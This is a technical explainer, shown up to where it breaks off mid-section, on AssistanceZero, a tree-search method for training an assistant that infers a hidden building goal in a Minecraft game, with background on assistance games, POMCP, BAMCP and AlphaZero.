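# AssistanceZero: tree search over predicted goals in a Minecraft building game

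## The building game and the hidden goal

AssistanceZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training AI assistants to help a person without knowing the person's goal. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2025 and tested it in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. A human player builds a house from a blueprint. The assistant works on the same plot but cannot see the blueprint or communicate with the human, so it can learn the goal only from the human's moves. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report that the assistant digs out a foundation once the human has traced its outline, and lowers a wall it has built too high after the human breaks a single block. In their study with 16 people, the assistant reduced the number of blocks that participants had to place and break,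 though participants found an experienced human helper even more useful.

The name alludes to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero can plan by looking ahead because the rules of chess determine where each move leads and who has won. An assistant that does not know the goal lacks both pieces of information, and AssistanceZero lets it look ahead without them.

AssistanceZero reflects a broader view about how to train assistants. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators judge a model's responses and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a response that fools the annotator gets as much reward as a good one, and that judging responses one at a time does little to encourage a model to ask clarifying questions. They would rather reward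 the assistant for progress towards the user's actual goal, whether or not the user notices it. They model this formally as an assistance game.

### Two players, one reward

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward, but only the human knows the goal that fixes it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied such problems as "hidden-goal Markov decision processes", and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two-player form that later work uses. It consists of

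- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ for the assistant (R for "robot");
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the real one;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, on both actions and on the goal;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Each game begins with a first state and a goal drawn at random from a known distribution p(s₁, θ). Only the human sees the goal, which stays the same throughout the game. At every step, both players act at the same time, receive the same reward, and see each other's action, and the world moves to its next state.

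A policy is a rule for acting. The human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) gives a probability for each action in view of the state and the goal. The assistant's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) cannot use θ, so it uses the history h, meaning all states and actions of both players up to now. The value of a pair of policies is the discounted reward that they can expect to collect together:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

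A shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, as in a game about office supplies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. A robot that expects such a human can conclude only that θ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, and the pair earns 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the human makes one of each instead, and the robot takes this as a sign that the two items are worth nearly the same, the robot makes 50 of each and the pair earns 51.

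The better result needs two policies that fit each other, and searching for the best such pair takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the search reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent who cannot see part of the state. That agent is an imaginary coordinator who does not know the goal and who, at every step, gives the human a rule specifying an action for each possible goal. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), one such rule has the human prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. The coordinator therefore chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations at each step. With ten human actions and ten goals, there are ten billion possible rules for the human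 alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still cites this computational burden as the reason the reduction has no use in practical problems.

### Holding the human fixed

Laidlaw and colleagues take an easier approach, closer to that of Fern and colleagues, who treated the human as part of the assistant's environment. Laidlaw's group fixes one human policy and looks for the best response to it, which is the assistant policy that earns the most shared reward alongside it. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding a best response amounts to solving a POMDP in which only the assistant makes decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the assistance POMDP.

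The full state of the assistant's decision problem is the pair (s, θ), where θ is the human's goal, but the assistant sees only s. The action set is just the assistant's own, Aᴿ, rather than an exponentially larger one. When the assistant acts, the environment draws a human action from πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), applies both actions and assigns the reward. The assistant then observes the new state and the human's action, which is evidence about the goal because the human chooses actions based on it.

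A belief is the assistant's probability distribution over goals, given the history. Because the fixed policy πᴴ tells how likely each action is under each goal, Bayes' rule gives the update after the human takes action aᴴ in state s:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

In an invented example, the goal house has either high walls or low walls, with equal probability at first. The human then adds a third row of blocks. If the human policy does this with probability 0.3 when the walls should be high and 0.01 when they should be low, since people make mistakes, the odds for high walls go from 1:1 to 30:1, a belief of about 97%. The assistant's own actions don't change the belief, because the assistant chose them without knowing θ.

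If the human's policy depends only on the state and the goal, then the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal contain everything in the history that the assistant can use. Laidlaw and colleagues assume such a policy in their definition, and they cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The corollary in the 2016 paper is weaker, because it lets the optimal pair of policies depend on both the current state and the assistant's belief, which itself depends on the earlier history. The human without a memory is therefore a simplification. Laidlaw and colleagues drop it in their experiments because a simulated human with a memory predicted real players better. An assistant whose policy uses the whole history can handle either kind of human.

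Holding the human's policy fixed has two drawbacks. The human in an assistance POMDP no longer works out how best to teach this particular assistant, so the paperclip-maker's trick is available only if the fixed policy includes it. The assistant's best response is also best only for that policy, so an assistant that works well with an unrealistic simulated human may be no help to a person.

The one-player problem is still hard. Fern and colleagues proved that a hidden goal makes planning PSPACE-complete even when the world has no randomness, so computer scientists do not expect any efficient algorithm to solve it in general. They also point out that the proof relies on odd cases in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. People building houses reveal much more, so a method could still do well on realistic cases.

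### The building site

Laidlaw and colleagues built the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) for their experiments. It takes place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each of the 1,100 locations holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can do nothing, move one location in any of six directions, break a block, or place one. To break a block, the player chooses a location, and to place one, the player chooses a location and a block type. Players have limited reach and cannot break air, so most actions are impossible at any given moment.

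Laidlaw and colleagues say there are over 20,000 actions but don't break the number down. The breakdown can be worked out from the output layout of their neural network. Each of the 1,100 locations has ten place actions, ten give actions (handing a block of some type to a player who stands there) and one break action. The other seven actions are the six moves and doing nothing. The total is 1,100 × 21 + 7 = 23,107. The experiments don't use the 11,000 give actions, which belong to a variant of MBAG in which players must first gather blocks from a palette at the edge of the grid. They use the variant with unlimited blocks, which leaves 12,107 actions. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this variant harder for an assistant, since in the other one it could help by fetching materials without understanding anything about the house.

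An episode ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps. Minecraft is too slow for the amount of play reinforcement learning needs, so MBAG uses a separate simulator that is about 100 times as fast and connects to the real game when people take part. Human players see the goal as a transparent blueprint over the plot.

The blueprints are houses that people designed. For *CraftAssist*, a Facebook AI Research project on a Minecraft bot that takes instructions in chat, Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) recorded crowd workers building 2,586 houses. Each worker built alone, with unlimited materials and a 30-minute limit, and got no guidance on what the house should look like. MBAG needs a gap of one block on every side, so a goal can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8. Laidlaw and colleagues shrink larger houses to fit if they are up to twice that size. They use separate sets of houses for training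 and testing, so the assistant is always tested on houses it has not seen before.

Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals in MBAG at about 10⁴⁰⁰, against fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games, which mostly used small two-dimensional grids and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. They do not derive the figure, but its order of magnitude is believable. A 9 × 8 × 8 space has 576 locations, and filling each with any of ten block types gives 10⁵⁷⁶ combinations, nearly all of them random jumbles of blocks. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it counts every conceivable grid in MBAG, where the houses come from a stock of a few thousand, but only the goals that could actually occur in the earlier games. Still, an assistant that had only memorised the training houses would be of little help with the test houses, a problem that does not arise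 in a game with ten known goals. The number of possible goals also rules out the obvious way to store a belief, a table with one probability per goal.

The problem is approachable because houses are regular. Walls tend to be straight and made of one material, and roofs repeat from row to row, so the assistant can infer many blocks from a few that the human places. Tasks also differ in how much the assistant must know. Digging a foundation requires little more than the outline of the house, while placing decorations requires specific information about that house.

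### What a block is worth

The reward in MBAG comes from the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid s into the goal θ. Each step pays the amount by which that distance shrinks:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the grid after both players have acted. (The formula as published has the two terms the other way round, which would punish correct building. The explanation beside it, +1 for a correct action and −1 for an incorrect one, fits the order above.)

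If the blueprint shows stone at a location that is now empty, that location adds 1 to the distance because one placement would fix it. A player who places stone there earns +1 for both players. Placing a block in a doorway that should stay open gives a reward of −1, because the block will have to be broken. Breaking a dirt block where the foundation should go also earns +1.

If wood is placed where stone belongs, someone must break the wood and then place the stone. That takes two actions instead of one, so by the definition the mistake has a reward of −1. However, Laidlaw and colleagues write in an appendix on training a rival assistant that a wrong block type has a reward of 0. The instructions for their released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, point to recorded human games in folders whose names include a reward of −1 for wrong placements. The value −1 agrees with the definition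 and is probably the intended one, but neither document shows which value applied while the assistants trained. The difference matters when an assistant is certain that a wall block belongs in a given spot but considers three materials equally likely. Guessing the material has an expected reward of −1/3 if a wrong type gets −1, and +1/3 if it gets 0.

Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, regardless of who placed the blocks or whether mistakes were made and later repaired. An assistant therefore adds nothing to that total if the human would finish the house alone, but it can increase the total if the human would run out of time. With discounting, an assistant can also increase the reward by placing correct blocks sooner. Laidlaw and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.95, so a correct block 20 steps from now is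 worth a little over a third of a correct block now. The reward doesn't include the human's effort, even though the number of actions the human has to take is one of the main measures by which Laidlaw and colleagues judge their assistants. They rely on higher reward going together with less human effort, which it usually will when an assistant places blocks that the human would otherwise have had to place.

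### Tree search and AlphaZero

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) chooses a move by simulating possible continuations. It grows a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. Each simulation follows branches down from the root until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, estimates how good it is, and works back up the path, using the estimate to update a running average for each move. Early versions made this estimate by playing the game to the end more or less at random.

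AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues presented in 2017, obtains it from a neural network. For any position the network outputs a value, which is a forecast of the final result, and a prior, which is a probability for each move before any search has taken place. At each position inside the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest score

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, P(a) is its prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from this position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 16 times. It tried one move 12 times, with an average of 0.50 and a prior of 0.5, and a second move 4 times, with an average of 0.45 and a prior of 0.4. The first scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 4/13, about 0.65. The second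 scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.77, so it gets the next simulation despite its lower average. Its exploration bonus shrinks as its count rises, so the search will keep choosing it only if its results stay good.

After the simulations, AlphaZero favours moves according to their visit counts at the root. A move that many simulations chose looked promising at first and still did after further search.

AlphaZero also learns from these visit counts. They usually favor better moves than the prior does, because the search has looked ahead at the consequences. AlphaZero therefore trains the prior to match the counts, and trains the value to match the results of games it has played against itself. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which provides better targets for the next round. Over time, the network learns much of what the search found and can play respectably without any search.

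Tree search requires the program to work out the next state and the reward for any move it considers. In the building game it can't work out either, because both depend on the human's hidden goal. The goal determines the reward for placing a block, and it also influences what the human does in the same step, which affects the next state. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both the goal and the human's next action. Earlier planners for hidden states, such as POMCP, made a new guess about the hidden part of the state for each simulation and searched as if that guess were true.

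## Earlier tree search for hidden states and hidden goals

POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning) adapts tree search to problems in which the agent cannot see the whole state. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) tested it on problems including the game Battleship. Ships are hidden on a 10 × 10 grid. Each turn, the player fires at one cell and learns only whether the shot hit. The game has about 10¹⁸ possible states, too many to store a probability for each.

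POMCP therefore represents its belief by a set of sample states, called particles. In Battleship each particle is a complete arrangement of ships, and more probable arrangements make up more of the set. To choose a shot, POMCP runs many simulations, each of which goes as follows:

1. Draw one particle at random and treat it as the true state until the simulation ends.
2. Start at the root of the tree, which represents the real history so far. Below the root, branches for actions alternate with branches for observations, so a node further down represents a possible continuation such as "fire at C4, miss".
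3. At a node with history h, choose the action a with the highest score V(ha) + c × √(log N(h) / N(ha)). V(ha) is the average return of the simulations that took a there, and N counts visits.
4. Pass the state and the action to a simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Follow the branch for that observation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. Add a node for it, and estimate its value by playing on at random until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
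6. Go back up the path and update the counts and averages.

The scoring rule, UCB1, adds an exploration bonus to an average, as AlphaZero's does, but it has no prior favoring promising moves. An untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search must try every action at a node once before repeating any. Silver and Veness could reduce this problem by adding knowledge of the game by hand. In Battleship, where ships may not touch, even diagonally, they initially favored cells that could still contain a ship.

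When time runs out, POMCP takes the action with the highest average and receives a real observation. To build a new set of particles, it repeatedly draws an old one, applies the real action to it in the simulator, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. After a miss at C4, this removes every arrangement with a ship at C4. The branch matching the real action and observation becomes the root of the next tree and keeps the states that earlier simulations left there. POMCP discards the rest of the tree.

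Each real observation eliminates some particles, so over a long game they can run out, or the only ones left can be copies of a few wrong arrangements. Silver and Veness add new particles by altering old ones. In Battleship, they swap two ships or move a few to new places, and keep the result if it is legal.

They proved that, if the belief is correct and c is suitably chosen, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as simulations accumulate. In practice, POMCP also did well with far fewer simulations than the proof requires. On a simulated Mars-rover problem with 247,808 states, four seconds of search matched a leading solver that had computed for about 1,000 seconds in advance. In a version of Pac-Man with limited senses and about 10⁵⁶ states, POMCP scored 260 on average without hand-written hints, compared with 130 for random simulations without a tree. The tree helped much less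 in Battleship, where shots differ only slightly in value but the outcomes of single simulations vary widely. All these problems have many states but few actions to choose from, with four in Pac-Man and at most 100 in Battleship.

### Unknown rules as a hidden state

An agent may see exactly where it is but not know how its world works, for instance how often its moves fail. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) treat the unknown rules as another hidden variable, so the agent's belief is a probability distribution over models of the world. Their algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), searches for the best action, taking into account everything the agent might learn later.

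A tree search could update its belief at every node, using the observations simulated on the way there, but this is too slow for most kinds of belief. BAMCP instead uses root sampling, a shortcut from POMCP. It draws one model from the belief at the root for each simulation, keeps that model throughout, and never updates the belief inside the tree.

An agent that has just watched ten moves fail should change its beliefs about the world. Guez and colleagues proved that the simulations reaching each node reflect this change, even though the search doesn't apply Bayes' rule there. In the previous section's house example, the human adds a third row of blocks with probability 0.3 if the walls should be high and 0.01 if they should be low. Of 1,000 simulations, about 500 draw high walls and 500 draw low ones. About 150 of the first group and 5 of the second then reach the node where the human has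 added a third row, which gives the same 30:1 ratio as Bayes' rule.

The proof requires that the agent's simulated choices not depend on which model the simulation drew, so all simulations that reach a node share the same averages. If the search chose actions to suit the drawn model, it would plan for an agent that always knows the true model and so has no reason to gather information.

Planning with the average of all the models can also lead to the wrong choice. Guez and colleagues compare a machine that always pays 0.5 with one that pays 1 with an unknown probability. In one of their cases, the best estimate of that probability is about 47%, so an agent that considers only the average chooses the certain payment. With a discount factor of 0.95, the uncertain machine is slightly better, because the agent can keep playing it if it pays often and switch to the certain one if it doesn't. BAMCP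 eventually finds the better choice, but slowly when the two are this close.

BAMCP also saves work by sampling only the parts of a model that a simulation visits. In a maze with 264 states, this made it 35 times as fast. Guez and colleagues also tested it on an infinite grid in which each row and column has a hidden parameter, and a cell's two parameters determine how likely it is to contain a reward. No computer could sample a complete model of that grid, but a simulation that crosses twenty cells needs only a few of the parameters. BAMCP collected less reward when they swapped the assumptions about rows and columns. An assistant that infers a person's goal using wrong assumptions about how people act faces the same risk.

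*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP keeps a belief about how the world changes but assumes the agent knows the reward. The assistant in the building game instead knows how blocks behave and has to work out the reward.

### Helpers that guess the goal

Fern and colleagues described assistance as a POMDP with a hidden goal in 2007, three years before POMCP. Fern and Tadepalli introduced the name hidden-goal MDP in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), and the longer 2014 article develops the model. Fern and colleagues suggest picturing it as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one for each goal, that share the same states. At the start of an episode, the assistant faces one of these problems but does not know which.

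POMCP can be applied to the assistance POMDP with almost no change to root sampling. Each simulation draws a goal θ from the belief and keeps it to the end. It samples the human's actions, which serve as the observations, from πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and calculates reward according to θ.

Fern and colleagues mostly used methods that needed less computation, because they found general POMDP solvers too slow, especially for an assistant that keeps revising its model of the user. Their assistant estimates the probability of each goal and picks an action that looks good in the short run, sometimes after a limited search. They justified this approach for a restricted class of problems, in which the assistant suggests an action at each step and the user either takes it, if it is useful, or ignores it without penalty. In these problems, the short-sighted assistant's expected loss relative to an assistant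 that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. They tested their methods with people in two game-like environments and on a desktop task in which the assistant offers shortcuts to the folder it expects the user to want. The assistant substantially reduced users' work in all three.

A short-sighted assistant can miss actions whose benefit comes later. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) introduced computer-controlled sidekicks for cooperative games that plan with an explicit belief about what their human ally intends. Such a sidekick can act to reveal the ally's intention, or hedge between several possibilities. If it cannot tell which of two doors the ally is heading for, it might wait where it can reach either. Nobody has to program that behaviour separately, since it follows from planning over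 what the sidekick may observe next.

Robotics researchers have used the same approach with physical helpers. In *How to be Helpful?*, Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017) programmed a robot to help with furniture assembly by holding parts, bringing tools and clearing them away. The robot observes almost nothing of the task and learns the user's preferences as they work together. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) combined a hidden goal with unknown abilities. Their robot helps a person collect the items on a shopping list that only the person knows, and neither can pick up every item. A failed attempt to pick something up is therefore evidence about both the person's abilities and the list. In simulation, their planner beat a standard POMCP planner that had no model of abilities. They assume a finite set of possible goals. They also assume that the human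 follows a fixed policy, because otherwise the robot would have to plan for a human who is also planning for the robot.

### A human who responds to the plan

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik and colleagues, 2018) addresses that harder case. In the POMDP of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the imaginary coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations at each step. Malik and colleagues reduce this to |Aᴿ|, the number of actions available to the robot.

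The saving comes from the order in which a standard exact method, value iteration, does its work. It starts at the end of the game and moves backwards. When it evaluates a plan σ for the robot, it has already computed how the robot will respond to each human action and what that response is worth under each goal. Since the human knows the goal, the planner can calculate the value of each of her actions from her own point of view:

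Q_H(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) × α(s′), summed over all s′

Here, s includes the goal, aᴿ is the first action of the plan, T is the probability of moving to s′, and α(s′) is the value at s′ of the part of the plan that follows aᴴ. The planner then assumes that the human takes the action with the highest value, so it does not need to list every rule the human might follow. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting plan is still optimal. The planner can also allow for human error by giving each action a probability that rises with its value.

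They tested the method on their cooking game, in which a robot helps to prepare a dish without being told the recipe. With four ingredients and four recipes, each player has five actions, counting doing nothing, and the coordinator would have 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 combinations. The new method leaves five. The first test used only two ingredients and measured how long it took to find an exact solution:

| Recipes | Standard value iteration | With the new update |
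|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

A third ingredient was enough to keep the standard method from finishing within two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

Malik and colleagues also adapted POMCP. At each node, their version keeps a separate running value of every human action for every goal, and uses these values to simulate the human's actions. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, it reached an average value of 0.631 (±0.221), against 0.429 (±0.183) for ordinary POMCP. Given these spreads, the comparison alone is weak evidence. The difference was clearer in larger games with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, which only the adapted version solved within 30,000 samples. In a second test, on a Mars rover that a human and a robot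 control in turn, ordinary POMCP ran out of memory once the robot could take more than one step per turn.

The human in these games reacts to the robot's plan, so she can choose actions to teach the robot. AssistanceZero's human follows a fixed policy, so there are no human decision rules to eliminate. The remaining difficulty is the number of goals. The 2018 method offers little help with this because it stores a value for every goal, which is easy for six recipes but hard for a large number of goals.

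### Too many goals to sample

With about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, no planner can store a value for each. A sampling planner such as POMCP doesn't need to, and it handled Pac-Man's 10⁵⁶ states, so the number of goals alone doesn't rule it out. The difficulty is updating its particles, which are sampled guesses about the hidden state, to match the human's actions.

If each block the human places rules out half of the remaining candidate houses, about one candidate in a billion is left after 30 blocks, and a million particles drawn at the start would probably all be gone. Real evidence is less clear-cut because people make mistakes, but the particles would still concentrate on the few candidates that fit least badly. In Battleship the remedy was to move a ship. Altering a house at random is less likely to produce a plausible one, because a longer wall needs a longer roof and perhaps another window.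 The planner could use the training houses as its candidates, but they don't include the test houses.

The human policy causes a second problem. The planner updates its belief using the probability of the human's latest action under each candidate goal, and it must generate a new human action at every step of a simulation. Both take little computation in the cooking game. But the human model that Laidlaw and colleagues used for their final assistant runs its own tree search for every action, so each step of a simulation would contain a complete search.

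The number of possible moves adds to the difficulty. The game has more than 20,000 actions, and although most are impossible at any given moment, UCB1 would have to try every remaining one at a node before repeating any. The human's possible replies divide the simulations further, leaving fewer for each node below the root. Random play could not make up for this, because blocks of random types in random places are nearly always wrong and would be little help in judging whether the last sensible move was good.

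These are reasons to expect ordinary POMCP to fail in the building game, but they don't show that it would. Laidlaw and colleagues compare AssistanceZero mainly with imitation learning and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not plan. Those comparisons don't include a planner that uses particles and a good generator of plausible houses.

### Learned beliefs and learned models

A neural network can produce a belief about a hidden state without listing every candidate. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2021 with Learned Belief Search on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Earlier search programs for the game kept track of every hand a player might hold. Learned Belief Search instead trains a network to predict the hand from what has happened so far in the game. The training is ordinary supervised learning, since the computer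 that runs the practice games has access to the true cards. During play, the search samples possible hands from the network's predictions.

Laidlaw and colleagues say their method of learning a belief is similar to that of Learned Belief Search. Their simulator stores the blueprint of every practice house, which provides the correct answers for training. But Learned Belief Search predicts cards one at a time, each based on those already predicted, so that the cards in a sampled hand fit together. AssistanceZero's network gives separate probabilities for each location on the building site. This takes 11,000 numbers instead of 10⁴⁰⁰, but it doesn't record which blocks belong together.

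A learned belief also lets AssistanceZero form a new belief at every node of the tree, because the network takes a real or imagined history and returns a belief in a single pass. Guez and colleagues designed BAMCP to avoid this step. However, AssistanceZero loses their guarantee, because their proof, like the one for POMCP, assumes that the belief at the root is correct, and a trained network only approximates it.

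MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, extended AlphaZero to search without being given the rules of the game. It plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. One network turns observations of the game into an internal state, and a second predicts the next internal state and the reward for each action. The tree search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero showed that a program can plan well with a learned model, provided the model predicts what matters for choosing actions.

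Laidlaw and colleagues point to two of MuZero's assumptions that fail in assistance games. The first is that the program can observe the full state. Two half-built houses can look identical but have different blueprints, so the correct block for one can be wrong for the other. The second is that an action has only one possible result. After the assistant places a block, the human may carry on building, walk away or break the block. MuZero predicts only one result, so its search tree has no separate branch in which the human breaks the block, and the assistant cannot plan how to respond to that correction.

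AssistanceZero learns less of its model than MuZero does. It uses the known rules for placing and breaking blocks, and learns to predict only the goal and the human's next action. Its search takes one smaller technique from MuZero, rescaling values to a range from 0 to 1. The table lists the main components and the closest earlier method for each.

| Component of AssistanceZero | Closest ancestor | What is different |
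|---|---|---|
| Goal as the hidden part of the state, human as part of the environment | Hidden-goal MDPs of Fern and colleagues | Both players act at the same time |
| Search tree made of histories | POMCP | No particles and no random play |
| Learned prior and value | AlphaZero | The network reads a history, since the state is partly hidden |
| Belief from supervised learning | Learned Belief Search | Separate predictions for each location |
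| Planning with learned predictions | MuZero | Known block rules, and several possible human replies to each action |

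## How AssistanceZero chooses an action

To choose each action for the assistant, AssistanceZero runs a neural network on the history of the game so far, then uses the network's predictions to simulate possible continuations, 100 during training and 20 in tests. In each simulation, the assistant tries an action, the human makes a predicted move at the same time, and the network estimates how much reward the pair will earn. The assistant is most likely to take the action that began the most simulations.

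### A network with four heads

For each of the 1,100 locations, the network receives the type of block there, which player (if any) is standing there, and which player last placed or broke a block there. The last of these distinguishes the human's work from the assistant's. The network also receives the time step and the players' inventories, but not the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same basic design for some of their human models, which do receive the blueprint.

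Six blocks of convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring locations. Each block extends the reach by at least two locations in every direction. Together they can carry information across the whole site, so a prediction about the roof can depend on a corner of the foundation. Two more blocks are LSTMs (long short-term memory), which carry information from one time step to the next. The current grid can show that the human was the last to change a location that is now empty, but the network needs memory to tell which type of block the human removed.

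The network has four output branches, which researchers call heads:

- The **policy head**, π(aᴿ | h), gives a probability for each action the assistant could take. The search uses it as its prior. Impossible actions get a probability of zero.
- The **value head**, V(h), gives a single number, a forecast of the discounted reward that the two players will collect from now on.
- The **goal head**, p(θ | h), gives ten probabilities for each location, one for each block type that the blueprint might show there.
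- The **human action head**, p(aᴴ | h), gives a probability for each action the human may take next.

The policy and value heads come from AlphaZero, while the goal head and the human action head are new.

The human action head saves a lot of computation, because it predicts the next action directly from the history and does not need the tree search that the simulated human runs for every action. If both new heads were perfect and the human had no memory, its output would equal the human policy averaged over the possible goals:

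p(aᴴ | h) = Σ p(θ | h) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), summed over all θ

The network never calculates this sum, however, and nothing forces the two heads to agree with it.

### Which action to simulate

At every node of the search tree that it passes through, a simulation picks the assistant action with the highest score

Q(h, aᴿ) + c × π(aᴿ | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴿ))

This is AlphaZero's rule, known as PUCT, except that it uses a history instead of a board position. As before, Q is an average return and N counts visits. Laidlaw and colleagues set the constant c to 1.

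The formula adds a value to an exploration bonus, so the two need similar scales. AlphaZero's values lie between −1 and 1. In the building game, a value is a discounted total of rewards, which would approach 40 if both players did something correct at every step. AssistanceZero therefore rescales the values at each node so that the lowest value seen there becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. MuZero instead uses a single range for the whole tree, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019).

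The choice of range matters when the actions at a node differ only slightly in value. Suppose the values at one node run from 7.9 to 8.6, while values in the whole tree run from 2 to 12. If one action has an advantage of 0.3, that becomes 0.43 on the node's scale but only 0.03 on the tree's. The exploration bonus would easily outweigh an advantage of 0.03. Rescaling by node also magnifies chance differences, so AssistanceZero benefits from estimates with little noise.

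An action that no simulation has tried has no average of its own. AssistanceZero gives it the average of all returns at the node so far. The example below uses the same range of 7.9 to 8.6, after nine simulations have passed through the node:

| Action | Prior | Visits | Average return | Rescaled | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.5 | 6 | 8.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Move left | 0.3 | 3 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
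| Break | 0.2 | 0 | 8.3 (borrowed) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.17 |

The next simulation tries breaking a block. If the untried action had started at the bottom of the scale, its score would have been 0.60 and the search would have tried placing a block again. MuZero starts untried actions at a value of 0, which would be very low in a game where ordinary values are around 8. POMCP goes to the opposite extreme and gives untried actions an infinite bonus. When untried actions start at the average, the search tries them early if the policy head gives them a high probability, and otherwise may never try them.

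AssistanceZero chooses an action in two stages, so the actions in this example are types of action. It first chooses among the types: doing nothing, moving in one of six directions, placing and breaking. To do this, it adds up the priors and visit counts of all actions of each type, combines their values in a similar way, and applies the formula to the types. If it selects breaking, it applies the formula again to choose a location. If it selects placing, it chooses a location and a block type.

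Without the first stage, placements would be at a disadvantage because their prior is split among so many of them. Suppose 200 possible placements evenly share a prior of 0.4, while moving left has a prior of 0.1. Each placement then has a prior of only 0.002, so its bonus is one-fiftieth of the bonus for moving left. The search would mostly try moves, even though the policy head gives placing a block four times the probability of moving left. With two stages, the first stage uses the full prior of 0.4 for placing a block.

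### The human's move and the expected reward

Once the simulation has an assistant action, it samples a human action from the human action head's distribution. Both players act at the same time, so neither choice depends on the other. The known rules for moving, placing and breaking determine the next state s′. The simulation then adds both actions and s′ to the history h to get h′. Each branch of the tree stands for a pair of actions, so one assistant action can lead to several nodes, depending on what the human does.

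The simulation also needs a reward for the step, although the true reward depends on the blueprint. AssistanceZero averages over the possible blueprints:

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × p(θ | h′), summed over all θ

The belief in this formula comes from h′ because the human's latest action is evidence about the goal. When the human places stone somewhere, stone probably belongs there, so the reward for placing it should reflect that.

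Summing over every possible house would take about 10⁴⁰⁰ terms. But the reward for placing a block at one location depends only on what the blueprint shows there, so the houses can be sorted into ten groups by their block type at that location. All the houses in a group give the same reward, so the calculation needs only each group's total probability, which the goal head provides. This reduces the sum to ten terms for each player's action, as long as both players don't change the same location at once.

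The result is even simpler if a wrong block type has a reward of −1, as the definition of the reward implies. If stone belongs in an empty location with probability p, placing it there has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. Breaking a block that belongs where it is with probability p has an expected reward of 1 − 2p. Moving and doing nothing earn 0. (If a wrong type had a reward of 0 instead, placing stone would have an expected reward equal to the probability of stone minus the probability of air.)

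### What separate probabilities leave out

Grouping the houses this way is exact even when the blocks depend on one another, because the expected reward of several placements is the sum of their separate expected rewards. But the goal head cannot represent those dependencies.

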